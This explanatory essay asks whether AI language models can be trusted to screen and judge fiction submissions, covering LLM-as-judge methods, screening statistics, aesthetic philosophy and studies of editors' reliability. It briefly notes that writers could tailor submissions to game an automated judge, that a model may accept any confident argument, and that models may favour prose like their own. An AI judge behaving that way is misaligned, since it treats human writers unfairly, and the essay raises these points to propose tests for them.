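# Can AI Be Trusted to Judge the Quality of Creative Work?

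## What a gatekeeper for creative work does, and what trusting a machine with it would require

A gatekeeper in the arts is a person or system that decides which submitted work goes forward. Magazine editors, literary agents, prize judges and film studio script readers all do this. Much of what they reject comes from the slush pile, which is made up of unsolicited submissions. A first reader usually goes through it and passes a fraction to the editor who decides. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now read a manuscript in seconds and give it a mark with reasons. They can also write manuscripts, and since 2023 machine-written submissions have added to piles that editors already struggled to read. Publishers therefore have a motive to give some of the reading to a model, which may be the same kind that wrote some of the submissions. Whether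 they should depends first on what the reading involves.

### One magazine's pile

The Bombay Literary Magazine appears three times a year, and its editors are unpaid. It stops accepting short fiction at 400 stories. Submissions for the August 2026 issue passed that limit in under three weeks, according to an essay by Tanuj Solanki, one of its eight editors, that Scroll.in republished. Six editors share the first round, reading 60 or more stories each, so each story gets roughly one reader. They vote about a quarter of the stories into the next round. The other two editors split those hundred or so, swap the ones they liked, and cut the list to about 20. All eight then read the 20, discuss each one in a meeting, and choose the final stories by consensus. Issue 63 carried eight or nine stories, which suggests an acceptance rate of about one in fifty.

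The magazine promises "at least four rounds" of evaluation in its guidelines, *Sending Us Your Work*, but only the stories that survive get that many. Solanki estimates that a published story has had 16 approving eyes on it, while a story rejected in the first round may have had only two eyes on it. The process protects much more against printing a bad story than against missing a good one.

Solanki admits that he is an imperfect reader. His share comes to about 240,000 words, which he tends to read in a couple of weeks close to the deadline. After a run of weak stories, he is less receptive to an odd, dense one, and he sometimes reads a paragraph without taking it in. Any machine proposed for the first round should be compared with a reader like him rather than an ideal one.

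### The jobs inside the job

"Gatekeeping" covers at least five jobs, and they need taste in very different amounts.

Checking eligibility requires almost no judgment. The Bombay magazine accepts unpublished work in English of 2,000 to 5,000 words, with one entry per writer. A word counter can check the length. Checking the genre takes some reading, partly because authors file stories under the wrong category to get round the cap.

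Clearly unready work is fairly easy to reject. Short Story Rex (2026), a newsletter critical of hasty editors, concedes that a lot of writing is instantly and obviously bad. Borderline work is harder to judge because a gatekeeper who reads quickly can mistake a deliberate departure from conventional storytelling for a failure to master it.

Gatekeepers rank the competent work mostly by taste. Every story left can hold a reader's attention, so they have to judge which does something better. The Bombay magazine's *People & Principles* gives more weight to how a piece is written than to what it is about or who wrote it, which is a real standard but not one that anybody can apply with a checklist.

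Choosing pieces for a magazine is a different job from ranking them, because an editor chooses a set. If the nine highest-ranked stories were all about a dead parent, no sensible editor would print all nine. In Lit Mag News' *what happens at an editorial meeting*, an editor at another magazine says her panel of eight considered fit with the theme, whether the magazine had already published the writer, variety across the issue, and how the pieces would read together. She also reports four-to-four votes and admits she can't say what decides between two pieces of equal merit.

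After selecting a work, a gatekeeper develops it with its author. A panel description in the *Program Guide* (2026) for Readercon, a speculative fiction convention in Massachusetts, lists acquisition, structural work with authors and line editing as distinct roles of a short-story editor. Diya Isha, in The Nation's *Confessions of an AI Editor* (2026), describes a startup founder who thought selection was the only editorial virtue and gave the remaining "drudgery" to an AI tool. The proposal for the slush pile would instead automate selection. But selection can depend on development, because an editor may accept a flawed story when she sees how to fix it, and a judge that scores only the submitted draft can't take that into account.

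### Is it good, and did a machine write it?

In May 2026, "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, became a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. It beat 7,806 rivals, according to New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026). Readers online said it sounded like ChatGPT, and Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates whether AI wrote a text, rated it 100% AI-written. Nazir denies using AI.

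The row that followed mixed two complaints. The New Statesman piece is about where the text came from. It argues that because the rules barred AI assistance, prizes should run a detector over their candidates and have human experts look at whatever it flags. A Financial Times columnist, in The Straits Times' *AI stories aren’t inevitably ‘not art’*, cared more about whether the story was any good. The columnist thought it wasn't, citing its description of a woman as "big in the way of women who never apologise to furniture", and wondered how a human panel could have picked it.

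A work's quality is a separate question from how it was written. Rie Qudan won Japan's Akutagawa Prize with a novel and then revealed at the ceremony that about 5 percent of it was verbatim ChatGPT, as Poets & Writers' *Managing Submissions in the Age of AI* recounts. Her disclosure changed what people knew about the book's origin, but not its text. The Scottish magazine Extra Teeth (2026) refuses any work written using AI, regardless of its quality.

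An editor who confuses quality with provenance will buy the wrong tool, because a quality score won't keep out competent machine prose and a detector will pass a dreadful story if a human wrote it. The two tools' mistakes also affect different people. Translunar Travelers Lounge's *ttls statement on ai generated stories* (2026) warns that false accusations fall more often on translated work, non-Western writers, people writing in a second language and the previously unpublished. A detector's flag also doesn't prove that a machine wrote the work. When Pangram classed the 2026 Caine Prize winner as AI-generated, the organisers opened an inquiry that was still running when The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* appeared, and the author's agency maintains that the work is his own. From here on, "judging" means judging quality unless provenance is specified.

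### How a language model acts as a judge

People turn a language model into an automated judge by giving it written instructions, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, includes sample wording. In the simplest format, the user tells the model to act as an expert evaluator, gives it one text, and requests its reasoning followed by a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The sample criteria are helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, which suit a chatbot's answers, but an editor of fiction would have to supply others.

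A rubric is a written list of criteria, such as voice, structure and originality, that the judge scores one by one, with a rule for adding up the marks. Rubrics make a verdict easier to inspect, but *SurveyEval* (2025), on machine-written academic surveys, reports that judges with only a rubric tend to be lenient and to bunch their scores near the top. If nearly all of a thousand stories score 8, a gatekeeper can't use the scores to choose among them. *SurveyEval* addressed this by showing the judge a human-written survey on the same topic as a reference point. That method transfers badly to fiction, where a new story isn't supposed to resemble an existing one.

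*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a simple predictor could forecast the judge's verdict better than chance from the rubric's text alone, without the answer being judged. Some of that may be legitimate, since a demanding criterion will fail most answers, and the paper reports only an association, not a cause. Still, an editor who rewords a criterion may change the marks without knowing it.

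In a pairwise comparison, the judge gets two works and says which is better. This avoids the bunching, because the judge has to pick one, and it is closer to what editors do with a shortlist. But *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) cites earlier findings that verdicts can change when the two texts swap places, or when the instructions are reworded without changing their meaning. Running each pair in both orders exposes the first problem but doubles the number of comparisons. Twenty stories make 190 pairs, and 1,000 stories make 499,500, though a sorting procedure can rank the 1,000 with about 10,000 comparisons.

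A reward model is a related device that learns from human choices. People pick the output they prefer from each pair, and training adjusts the model until its scores predict their picks. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores of A and B. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Developers then train a generator, the model that produces the text, by rewarding it for output that the reward model scores highly. One automated judge has therefore shaped the generator's prose before another evaluates it.

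Researchers often use a rank correlation to measure how closely such a judge agrees with an editor. It ranges from −1 (exactly opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). The common version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of works and d is the difference between a work's two ranks. If an editor ranks five stories 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8.

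A high correlation between a model's ranking and an editor's can hide the failure a publisher would mind most. If a model ranks 100 stories just as the editor does, but reverses the order of the top ten, the correlation is still 0.998. The editor's favourite is now in tenth place, so a magazine that printed the model's top nine would leave it out.

### The arithmetic of a gate

If 10 of 1,000 submissions are publishable, a gate that passes 90% of the good work and stops 90% of the rest will pass 9 good stories and lose 1. It will also stop 891 of the 990 weak stories and pass the other 99, which are false acceptances. The editor then has 108 manuscripts to read instead of 1,000, which is a large saving. The share of good stories rises from one in a hundred to one in twelve, but eleven of every twelve stories the gate passes are still weak.

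This gate is 90 percent accurate, but that figure is of little use to a buyer, because a gate that rejected everything would be 99 percent accurate.

More generally, let p be the share of publishable work in the pile, s the share of it that the gate passes, and t the share of the rest that it stops. The share of good work on the editor's desk is then ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − t)). Since p is tiny, changes in t affect this share far more than changes in s. Raising t from 90% to 99% means that about 10 weak stories arrive with the 9 good ones, instead of about 100. Raising s by the same amount leaves the desk looking much the same, because it only means that the tenth good story usually gets through. A publisher who adjusts the gate by how the desk looks will therefore keep making it stricter.

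An editor will spot a weak story that gets through screening within a few pages, but a good story that is screened out gets a form letter, and no one sees or records the false rejection. An essay at Strange Horizons objects to the word "gatekeeper" and calls editors magpies looking for shiny things. For an editor like that, losing a good story is worse than letting a weak one through.

The only direct check is for a person to read a sample of the rejections, ideally mixed with passed stories so that the reader doesn't know which are which. The gate above rejects 892 manuscripts, one of them good, so a random sample of 100 rejections has only an 11% chance of including it. Over ten such rounds of submissions, the chance of finding at least one wrongly rejected story rises to about 70%, assuming that the reader recognises it. A publisher who wants to know how many good stories the gate rejects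 therefore has to plan for years of reading rejected manuscripts.

### What trust would have to rest on

To trust an automated judge at the gate is to act on its rejections without rereading them. Five tests bear on whether anyone should.

The obvious requirement is that the machine agree with good human judges on the specific job it will do. A model that matches editors in identifying clearly unready work is qualified only to screen out such work. Agreement is also an imprecise target because editors disagree with each other. When eight editors split evenly, no machine can agree with all of them.

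A gatekeeper must also be fair to both human and machine writers. If models score text like their own higher than human readers would, a tendency called self-preference, human stories fall below the cutoff for reasons unrelated to their quality. Banning machine-written entries doesn't remove the problem, because some get in anyway and compete for the same places.

A machine judge is robust if it still works once writers know about it, and they will know. The US trade body BISG advertised one webinar, *AI & the Slush Pile*, that offered publishers help with AI screening and authors help with optimising their submissions for it. The newsletter Short Story Rex argues that scammers can already use editors' published wish lists and themed briefs as prompts. A scoring rubric would give them more detail to work from. Human editors fail this test too. Bona Books, a small press, bought an AI-written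 story, and the same newsletter complains that its editors fell for the premise.

Variety matters within an issue and even more across the field. In its newsletter, *the r word*, the Bombay magazine congratulates Amita Basu on a new collection, notes that it has published her twice and rejected her twice, and assures other rejected writers that their work will find its reader. That assurance is fair as long as the next magazine's reader has different tastes.

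Finally, someone has to answer for the decision. Anil Menon, the Bombay magazine's chief editor, writes in *Current Issue* that editors who relied on AI summaries of submissions while rejecting authors for using AI would be hypocrites. The Commonwealth affair showed how easily responsibility is diluted even among people. UnHerd's *Invasion of the literary bots* (2026) reports that the foundation called its judging "robust" and that Granta, which published the winners, said its staff had only copyedited them. But there was at least a named panel and chair to complain to. An editor who lets a model decline 892 manuscripts is responsible for each rejection and should be able to explain it to the writer.

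## Whether taste can be delegated: the philosophical arguments

### Hume's true judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume tried to reconcile two common-sense views about taste. People say it is fruitless to dispute about taste, since a feeling of pleasure can't be false. Yet nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton. Hume held that beauty is a feeling in the mind, not a quality of the object. But he thought some qualities of objects are naturally fitted to produce that feeling, and some people are much better than others at noticing them. He called these people true judges and defined the standard of taste as their joint verdict.

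Hume held that a true judge has delicacy, practice, experience of comparing works, freedom from prejudice, and good sense. He insisted that whether a given person has these qualities is a question of fact, open to argument and evidence, so we can ask the same question about a language model.

Hume explained delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. One finds it good except for a hint of leather, the other except for a hint of iron, and the company laughs at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Delicacy, in this story, is the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture. A publisher could test a model for it by planting a flaw in a good story, such as a paragraph of cliché, and checking whether the model reports it. The test also needs unaltered copies, because a model that reports cliché in every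 story would catch every planted case. Even a perfect score would cover only part of what Hume meant, because his delicate taster also feels the pleasure or distaste that the small ingredient produces.

Hume thought critics need practice both in an art generally and with each work they judge, because practice makes their feelings more exact. He considered a first reading hurried and noted that some florid writing pleases at first and then palls. A model has been trained on far more text than any editor has read, and it can reread a story many times. But rereading helps a person because she can compare her reaction with how she remembers feeling the first time, which a model can't do if it starts afresh on each run.

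Hume thought a critic should have compared works across the whole range of an art, because even a crude painting will impress someone who has seen nothing better. Training exposes a model to that range, but the model doesn't necessarily compare anything when an editor has it score manuscripts one at a time. *SurveyEval* reported bunched scores, which is roughly what we would expect from Hume's account.

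Hume's "Of the Standard of Taste" holds that a critic free of prejudice ignores friendship and rivalry, and also takes up the point of view of the audience for which the author wrote. A model has no friends or rivals among authors, though it may favour prose like its own. Taking up another audience's point of view is harder, and Hume himself did not always manage it. His essay calls the Koran a "wild and absurd performance" and says bad painting would impress "a peasant or Indian". Since Hume could define critical prejudice and still miss his own, we should not expect a model trained on centuries of such writing to identify its prejudices when asked. An editor could test for them better by changing only the setting or dialect of a story and checking whether the model's score changes.

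Of the qualities Hume requires in a critic, good sense is the closest to what language models already do. It involves grasping how the parts of a work fit together, and judging whether the characters reason as people in their circumstances would and whether the whole achieves its purpose. Hume thought that a sensible man with experience of an art could nearly always judge its beauty. But he was generalising about men, who all have feelings, so it doesn't follow that good sense would bring a capable model close to being a good judge.

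Hume therefore gives the buyer of an automated judge a useful list of separate abilities that can each fail and that experiments can check. But his account does not justify calling the product a true judge. If beauty lies in the feeling, a system that feels nothing has no verdict of its own, though it may still have good information about other people's verdicts. Hume regarded the rules of art as only general observations about what has pleased people, and a model trained on a few centuries of books and reviews contains many such observations.

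Hume also accepted that some differences of taste are nobody's fault. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and there is no standard for deciding between them. Eight editors of different ages bring several of these preferences to a meeting, but it isn't clear that running one model eight times would produce a similar range.

### What a rubric can't guarantee

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the British philosopher Frank Sibley examined taste through the words critics use. He pointed out that anyone of normal intelligence can confirm that a novel has many characters, but it takes taste to see that they never come to life. He accepted that a quality such as grace or vitality depends on plain features of the work, but denied that any list of such features, however long, guarantees the quality.

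Sibley argued that words such as "delicate" lack the kinds of conditions that settle whether other concepts apply. A square must have four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" is looser, but being good at chess can count only in a person's favour, and enough facts of that kind put the matter beyond denial. An offer and an acceptance make a contract unless something like fraud voids it. But someone can tell you that a vase is pale pink, gently curved and lightly mottled, and you can still doubt that it is delicate, because the same features might make it insipid. Similarly, regular metre gives one poem its power and makes another monotonous. The only firm rules Sibley allowed were negative, for example that a picture entirely in pale pastels can't be garish.

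Some criteria in a fiction rubric are plain, such as whether the point of view stays consistent or the protagonist faces a choice. An intern could score these, but meeting them all doesn't guarantee a good story, and many fine stories would miss a few. Other criteria, such as voice or emotional force, are aesthetic, and scoring them takes the taste that the rubric was meant to replace. A rubric made of aesthetic criteria splits one judgment of taste into several without turning taste into a procedure. That may still be worth doing, since it shows where two judges disagree, and experiments can test whether it makes verdicts more accurate.

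Sibley did not address how qualities like grace combine into an overall verdict, except in a footnote where he doubted that goodness in art has criteria either. A later essay, *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified*, goes much further and holds that aesthetic qualities are incommensurable even between very similar works, so people have no rational basis for comparing them. If that is right, adding an 8 for voice to a 5 for structure is meaningless. But an editor's shortlist would then have no rational basis either, so this is a poor argument for preferring an editor to an AI.

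Defenders of automated judging have a good reply to Sibley, since a trained model doesn't work from a list. It learns from examples, and what it learns is stored in billions of numerical weights that nobody wrote down as rules. Sibley himself said that people learn aesthetic words from examples. Getting its habits from culture doesn't disqualify the model, either. *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* (Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman, 2023) argues that the way people interpret art in museums is also not innate.

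Sibley imagined a similar case, in which a man with no taste works out generalisations about art by shrewd observation and often says the right thing. Sibley objected that the man is guessing, so he deserves no credit for taste even when he is right. He also thought the man unreliable, because a slight change in the object could ruin his calculations at any time.

A publisher could use a model despite the complaint about credit. The complaint about reliability is a prediction about how often a model will be wrong, and in 1959 Sibley had no evidence about a learner that had processed millions of texts. He granted that aesthetic qualities depend on the features of the work, so there is some relation, however irregular, between the words on the page and those qualities. Whether a model can learn that relation through training is an empirical question.

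Sibley's essay suggests two tests for an AI judge. The first is to make a small change that practised readers agree spoils a good poem, and see whether the model rates the poem lower. The second is to tell the model, with plausible reasons, that a limp poem is delicate, and see whether it agrees. Sibley thought the man without taste in his essay could never detect that deception. A model that accepts any confident explanation has the same defect, and authors will discover this.

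Sibley also observed that critics support a verdict by trying to help you see the quality for yourself. They point out a line, try a metaphor, or compare the work with another. A model can write this kind of criticism, and an editor can use it to check the verdict against her own reading, but she will do so only for the stories she opens. A model's reasons for rejecting a story can't support the verdict in this way unless someone reads the story alongside them.

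### Taking someone else's word

Many philosophers would see something wrong with adopting a model's aesthetic verdicts even if they turned out to be accurate. Richard Wollheim stated this position in 1980. According to his principle, now called the acquaintance principle, judgments of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and, outside very narrow limits, can't be passed from one person to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) traces the idea to Kant, who wrote that a hundred voices praising a poem won't force the inner agreement of a man who doesn't find it beautiful. Critics cite conceptual art as a counterexample, but Sauchelli's *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* argues that they are mistaken.

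The modern debate concerns pure testimony, where someone gives a verdict without reasons. A car owner can believe a mechanic who says the car needs a new muffler, but it seems odd to form a confident opinion that *Citizen Kane* is a great film because a magazine editor said so. Pessimists conclude that nobody can legitimately form an aesthetic judgment this way, while optimists think people can under the right conditions.

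Pessimists disagree about why we shouldn't rely on testimony for aesthetic judgments, and for a publisher that disagreement matters more than the label "pessimist". Some think testimony doesn't supply aesthetic knowledge. Others accept that it may, but hold that using it would violate some further norm. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has likened deferring to others to a marathon runner taking a taxi to the finish line. Nguyen's *Art as a Shelter from Science* (2023) describes appreciation as something like a game, with rules that people have adopted for the sake of the activity itself.

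If that is why second-hand verdicts are objectionable, the objection has little force for the slush pile. A first reader with 60 stories is choosing work for other people, and her own enjoyment is incidental. If the objection is instead that testimony supplies no knowledge at all, it applies fully, but it also applies to human first readers. At the Bombay magazine, the other editors accept each first-round rejection on one colleague's word, so either magazines have always done something illegitimate or testimony is good enough to support a rejection.

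The best support for delegation in this literature is a pair of cases from Nguyen's *The uses of aesthetic testimony*. In the first, a rich collector can see no beauty in a painting by Turner but hangs it in his bedroom for life because experts assure him that it is beautiful, which is absurd. In the second, the same man runs a small local museum and hangs the painting for the public on the same assurance, which seems quite reasonable. An editor choosing work for readers is much more like the man running the museum than the collector.

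The museum's experts had looked at the Turner, but with an automated judge it is unclear whether anyone has experienced the work. In *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery*, Nanay states the principle that an aesthetic judgment about something implies perceptually experiencing it. A model has processed every word of a story, but nobody can currently say whether it has experienced the story, because that is a question about machine consciousness. If it hasn't, its verdict is an inference from how people responded to other works, and pessimists tend to distrust inference as much as testimony. *Aesthetic Testimony and Aesthetic Concepts* (2024) adds that some aesthetic concepts are too fine-grained for certain forms of testimony to convey. That would be a serious problem for a text-only model judging paintings, but less so for one judging fiction, since it has processed the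 works themselves as well as critics' remarks about them.

Pessimists have to explain why it is fine to pick a film on a friend's recommendation. Robert Hopkins, as Nguyen reports, thinks the norm against relying on others' taste doesn't apply there because we have to choose before seeing the film. An editor can't quite claim this exemption, because she already has the manuscript and only lacks the time to read it.

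Two philosophers nearer the optimistic side raise practical worries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Aaron Meskin's view that people who pronounce on art are often unreliable, because of snobbery or poor education, and Rebecca Wallbank's view that listeners can't tell who is reliable. If a critic and I agree, that shows only that we have similar taste. Wallbank's worry matters less for a magazine, because its editor's taste is what it offers. The editor can check a model against her own past decisions to learn whether its judgments match her taste, without having to prove that her taste is correct.

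The acquaintance principle shows at most that an editor who hasn't read a story isn't entitled to call it bad. She can decline the story with a form letter without calling it bad. The principle doesn't settle whether a model's opinion is a sensible guide to which stories she should open, and she can find that out only by trying it.

### A gate that only forecasts

The case for delegation is strongest when it doesn't depend on the delegate having taste. On this view, a first reader's job is to forecast what the deciding editor or the magazine's readers will want. A first reader who can't stand ghost stories but recommends one because her editor loves them is forecasting. This requires a dependable link between a manuscript's contents and how people later respond to it, but the forecaster doesn't have to enjoy anything. Sibley's man without taste might be rather good at it. Some philosophers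 already treat a friend's film recommendation as a psychological prediction about what you will enjoy.

The claim is also easy to test. Researchers can seal the model's forecasts, have people read the whole pile, and compare the forecasts with the readers' judgments. Nothing in Hume, Sibley or Wollheim shows that the forecasts must be bad.

But someone has to decide whose response the model should predict. An editor's vote next week, a subscriber's pleasure, sales, and a reputation in fifty years are different targets, and commercial success in particular may be hard to predict. Editors' votes are the most convenient target because magazines record them. But a model trained to predict those votes would also learn to reproduce the effects of editors' lapses, such as Tanuj Solanki's impatience with an odd, dense story after a run of weak ones.

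Work that changes what people like is a harder problem. Nguyen (2021), in *Trust and Sincerity in Art*, calls art difficult when it takes much effort to appreciate and gives little early sign that the effort will be worthwhile. Difficult art is hard to tell from bad art on a first encounter. John Coltrane's late free jazz, for example, sounds like random noise to newcomers. People persist with such work because someone they trust tells them to, so their response depends partly on the gatekeeper's choice.

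An example with invented numbers shows how this can make a forecast misleading. Suppose 100 people read a difficult story without knowing anything about it, and 20 finish it and 16 like it. If 90 out of 100 finish a conventional story and 45 like it, the forecast strongly favours the conventional one. Now suppose a respected magazine prints the difficult story, and 75 people finish it because they trust the magazine. If they like it at the same rate as the first group, 60 people will like it. A magazine that relied on the forecast would have rejected the more popular story, even though the forecast was accurate for readers who came to it without a recommendation.

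The obvious fix is to forecast how readers will respond after publication, but the data come only from published work. Nobody knows how readers would have responded to the stories editors rejected, and the more unusual a story is, the fewer similar stories have been published. Hume wrote that if a supposed fault turns out to please people, it can't be a fault, and critics have to give up the rule against it. But that can happen only after someone reads the work and enjoys it. A system that screens work by forecasting from past responses therefore needs people to keep reading what it would have rejected.

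None of this shows that a model would reject original work, or that it would do so more often than a tired person. A model might even overrate oddness. A researcher could test this by collecting stories that several magazines rejected but readers later admired, and having the model rate them. Famous stories wouldn't work, because the model was probably trained on both the stories and the later praise. The stories would have to be recent or obscure enough that neither they nor the praise was in the training data.

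### The editor as one who vouches

Even a perfect forecast would leave something out, because a magazine that prints a story also vouches for it. Nguyen distinguishes trust from mere reliance. If a shelf we rely on collapses, we are disappointed, but if Ikea implied that the shelf could bear the load, we blame Ikea. Museum-goers trust curators to choose work for aesthetic reasons, and they would feel betrayed to learn that the exhibits were paid product placements, even if they had enjoyed the show. Readers can rely on a model as they rely on a shelf, but they can trust or blame only the magazine.

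A model therefore can't take over the vouching, however accurate it becomes, but this doesn't rule out using one to screen. In the earlier example, screening passed 108 of 1,000 manuscripts. An editor who reads all 108 and prints the nine she admires can fully vouch for those nine. She can't be sure they were the best nine submitted, but neither could an editor whose colleagues did the first round. If she starts relying on the model's high ratings to print stories she doesn't admire, her position weakens. The museum director did something similar with the Turner, but he could name people who had seen what he couldn't.

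Writers also trust the magazines they submit to. Nguyen observes that artists trust their audiences to put in effort, and a writer who submits a story expects an editor to be the first to do so. If the magazine encourages that expectation but has a model do the first reading, the writer can complain of being deceived, even if the rejection was correct. Disclosing that a model reads first would answer that complaint. Some writers would then submit elsewhere, and the magazine could measure how many.

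## How reliable human editorial judgement is

A model's error rate in screening submissions means little without the error rate of the people it would replace. The best-known attempts to measure how well editors judge used hoaxes.

### Prizewinners in disguise

In 1975 Chuck Ross, a freelance writer in Los Angeles, typed out 21 pages of Jerzy Kosinski's novel *Steps* and sent them to four publishers under the name Erik Demos. The novel had won the National Book Award in 1969 and sold over 400,000 copies, according to the Museum of Hoaxes' *Hoaxes Throughout History*. All four turned it down. Kosinski advised Ross to send the entire text next time, and Ross did so two years later. Time's *Books* puts the total at 14 publishers and 13 literary agents, none of whom recognised the book or took it on. One of the publishers was Random House, which had originally published it.

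The replies are more informative than the total. Houghton Mifflin, which published three other Kosinski novels, wrote that several people there had admired the style and that it reminded them of Kosinski, but that the episodes didn't add up to a satisfactory whole. These readers recognized the resemblance but still rejected the manuscript. Other recipients never formed an opinion of it. One agent had no time to read unsolicited fiction, and another agent's office had no record of receiving the manuscript.

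Calvert and Iredale (2006), in *Publishers toss Booker winners into the reject pile*, reported a similar test by The Sunday Times in London. The newspaper sent 20 publishers and agents the typed opening chapters of two Booker Prize winners from the 1970s, V. S. Naipaul's *In a Free State* and Stanley Middleton's *Holiday*. It received 21 replies, all rejections except one from an agent who expressed interest in Middleton's novel. If all 20 recipients got both books, nearly half of the 40 submissions went unanswered. Hensher, in *Don't blame publishers for failing to pick the best*, called the exercise a stunt and wrote that the result was everything the newspaper could have wished for.

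Both tests rely on a prize as proof that the editors were wrong, but a prize is only another panel's opinion. In *Jerzy Kosinski*, a critic at The Modern Novel sympathises with the publishers who rejected *Steps* and suspects that it won its award largely to make up for the failure to honour Kosinski's previous book. Rejections also depend on fit and fashion. An agent who found *Steps* too fragmented to be a good commercial bet was predicting sales for an unknown author, whereas the 400,000 copies carried a known author's name. Naipaul, when told about the rejections, said that the world had moved on since he wrote the novel.

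The tests also had no control group of ordinary manuscripts, so nobody knows whether the prizewinners did better than a typical submission. One agent told The Sunday Times that she gets up to 50 manuscripts a day and takes on at most six new writers a year. At 50 a day for 250 working days, she accepts about one manuscript in 2,000. Suppose gatekeepers are perceptive enough to give a disguised prizewinner a one-in-20 chance each, 100 times the usual rate. If they decide independently, all 27 will still reject it about a quarter of the time (0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25). Ross's result therefore doesn't show whether editors have no judgement or a great deal of it.

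### Asking experts separately

A better test gives the same works to several judges and measures how much they agree. The psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the standard procedure, the Consensual Assessment Technique, in 1982. Amabile and Pillemer (2012) explain in *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity* that the technique treats a product as creative to the extent that experts independently agree it is.

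The researcher collects works made in response to the same or a similar task and gives them to people with experience in the field. Each judge sees the works in a different random order and scores them against one another, without training, discussion or a rubric. The researcher then calculates the panel's reliability, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, and accepts the scores if reliability reaches 0.70. *A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) reports that when Amabile had three groups rate children's collages, art teachers reached 0.88 and psychologists 0.73. The judges rate creativity, which overlaps with literary quality but isn't the same as deserving publication.

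A panel's reliability estimates how closely its average scores would match those of another panel of the same size and kind. It rises with the number of judges, because their individual quirks cancel out. If two judges typically correlate at r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a panel of k judges a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Ten judges who correlate at only 0.5 therefore make a panel with a reliability of 0.91. A slush pile usually has one reader per story, so the reliability of a single judge matters more to a magazine, and we can calculate it from a panel's reliability by solving the formula for r.

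In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) had ten published poets and 106 college students rate about 200 short science-fiction poems that other students had written in ten minutes each. *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009) reports a companion study of short stories written in ten minutes, with ten published writers as the experts. The single-judge figures below are calculated from those in the two papers.

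| | Ten experts | One expert | Ten novices | One novice | Correlation between expert and novice averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Stories | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

Expertise made judges much more consistent. One writer's scores for the stories were about as reliable as the combined scores of ten students. But one expert's scores were still not very reliable, particularly for poems.

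An earlier study produced almost the same figures. In Baer, Kaufman and Gentile's *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products* (2004), 13 experts rated work that American 13- and 14-year-olds had written for school. The panel's reliability was 0.94 for stories and 0.87 for poems, which implies about 0.55 and 0.34 for one judge. Three random pairs of judges for each kind of writing agreed better, averaging 0.76 on stories and 0.66 on poems. But three of 78 possible pairs is a small sample, so the figures based on all 13 judges are safer to use.

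Agreement also depends on how much the works differ. Baer and colleagues attribute their high panel figures to an unusually wide range of ability among the pupils. Reliability is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between works. If real differences and a judge's quirks each contribute 1 unit of variance, her reliability is 0.5. On a shortlist without the weak stories, where real differences contribute only 0.25, the same judge's reliability is 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2. We should therefore expect editors to agree fairly well on which stories are clearly unready, but quite poorly on which of the last 20 to print.

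High agreement doesn't prove that the experts are right, either. The ten poets in the 2008 study had answered a notice on a website for alumni of a poetry workshop, so some of their agreement may come from shared training. Expertise also doesn't always help. Cseh and Jeffries cite one study in which three novices rating fashion illustrations agreed with each other as well as three experts did, and another in which novices' ratings of films correlated very highly with critics' ratings. In other research they cite, gifted novice writers judged poems and stories much as experts did, which is encouraging for magazines that rely on inexperienced first readers.

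### Trained readers, general readers and imitation

Those experiments compared students' work with other students' work, whereas *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) had readers choose between human and AI prose. Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitated 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions as the writers, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen.

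The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one written by a human and one by AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. Readers said which excerpt was better written and, with the author's original passage in front of them, which was closer to the author's style.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages that the writers were imitating. The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI excerpt.

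| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Closer in style | 51% | 80% |

The percentages for the fine-tuned models are the researchers' own, and those for the prompted models are approximate conversions of the researchers' odds ratios. Odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than percentages do. When trained readers judged the quality of the prompted models' writing, the odds ratio was 0.13, which the researchers describe as a nearly eightfold preference for human writing, but those readers still chose the AI excerpt more than a quarter of the time.

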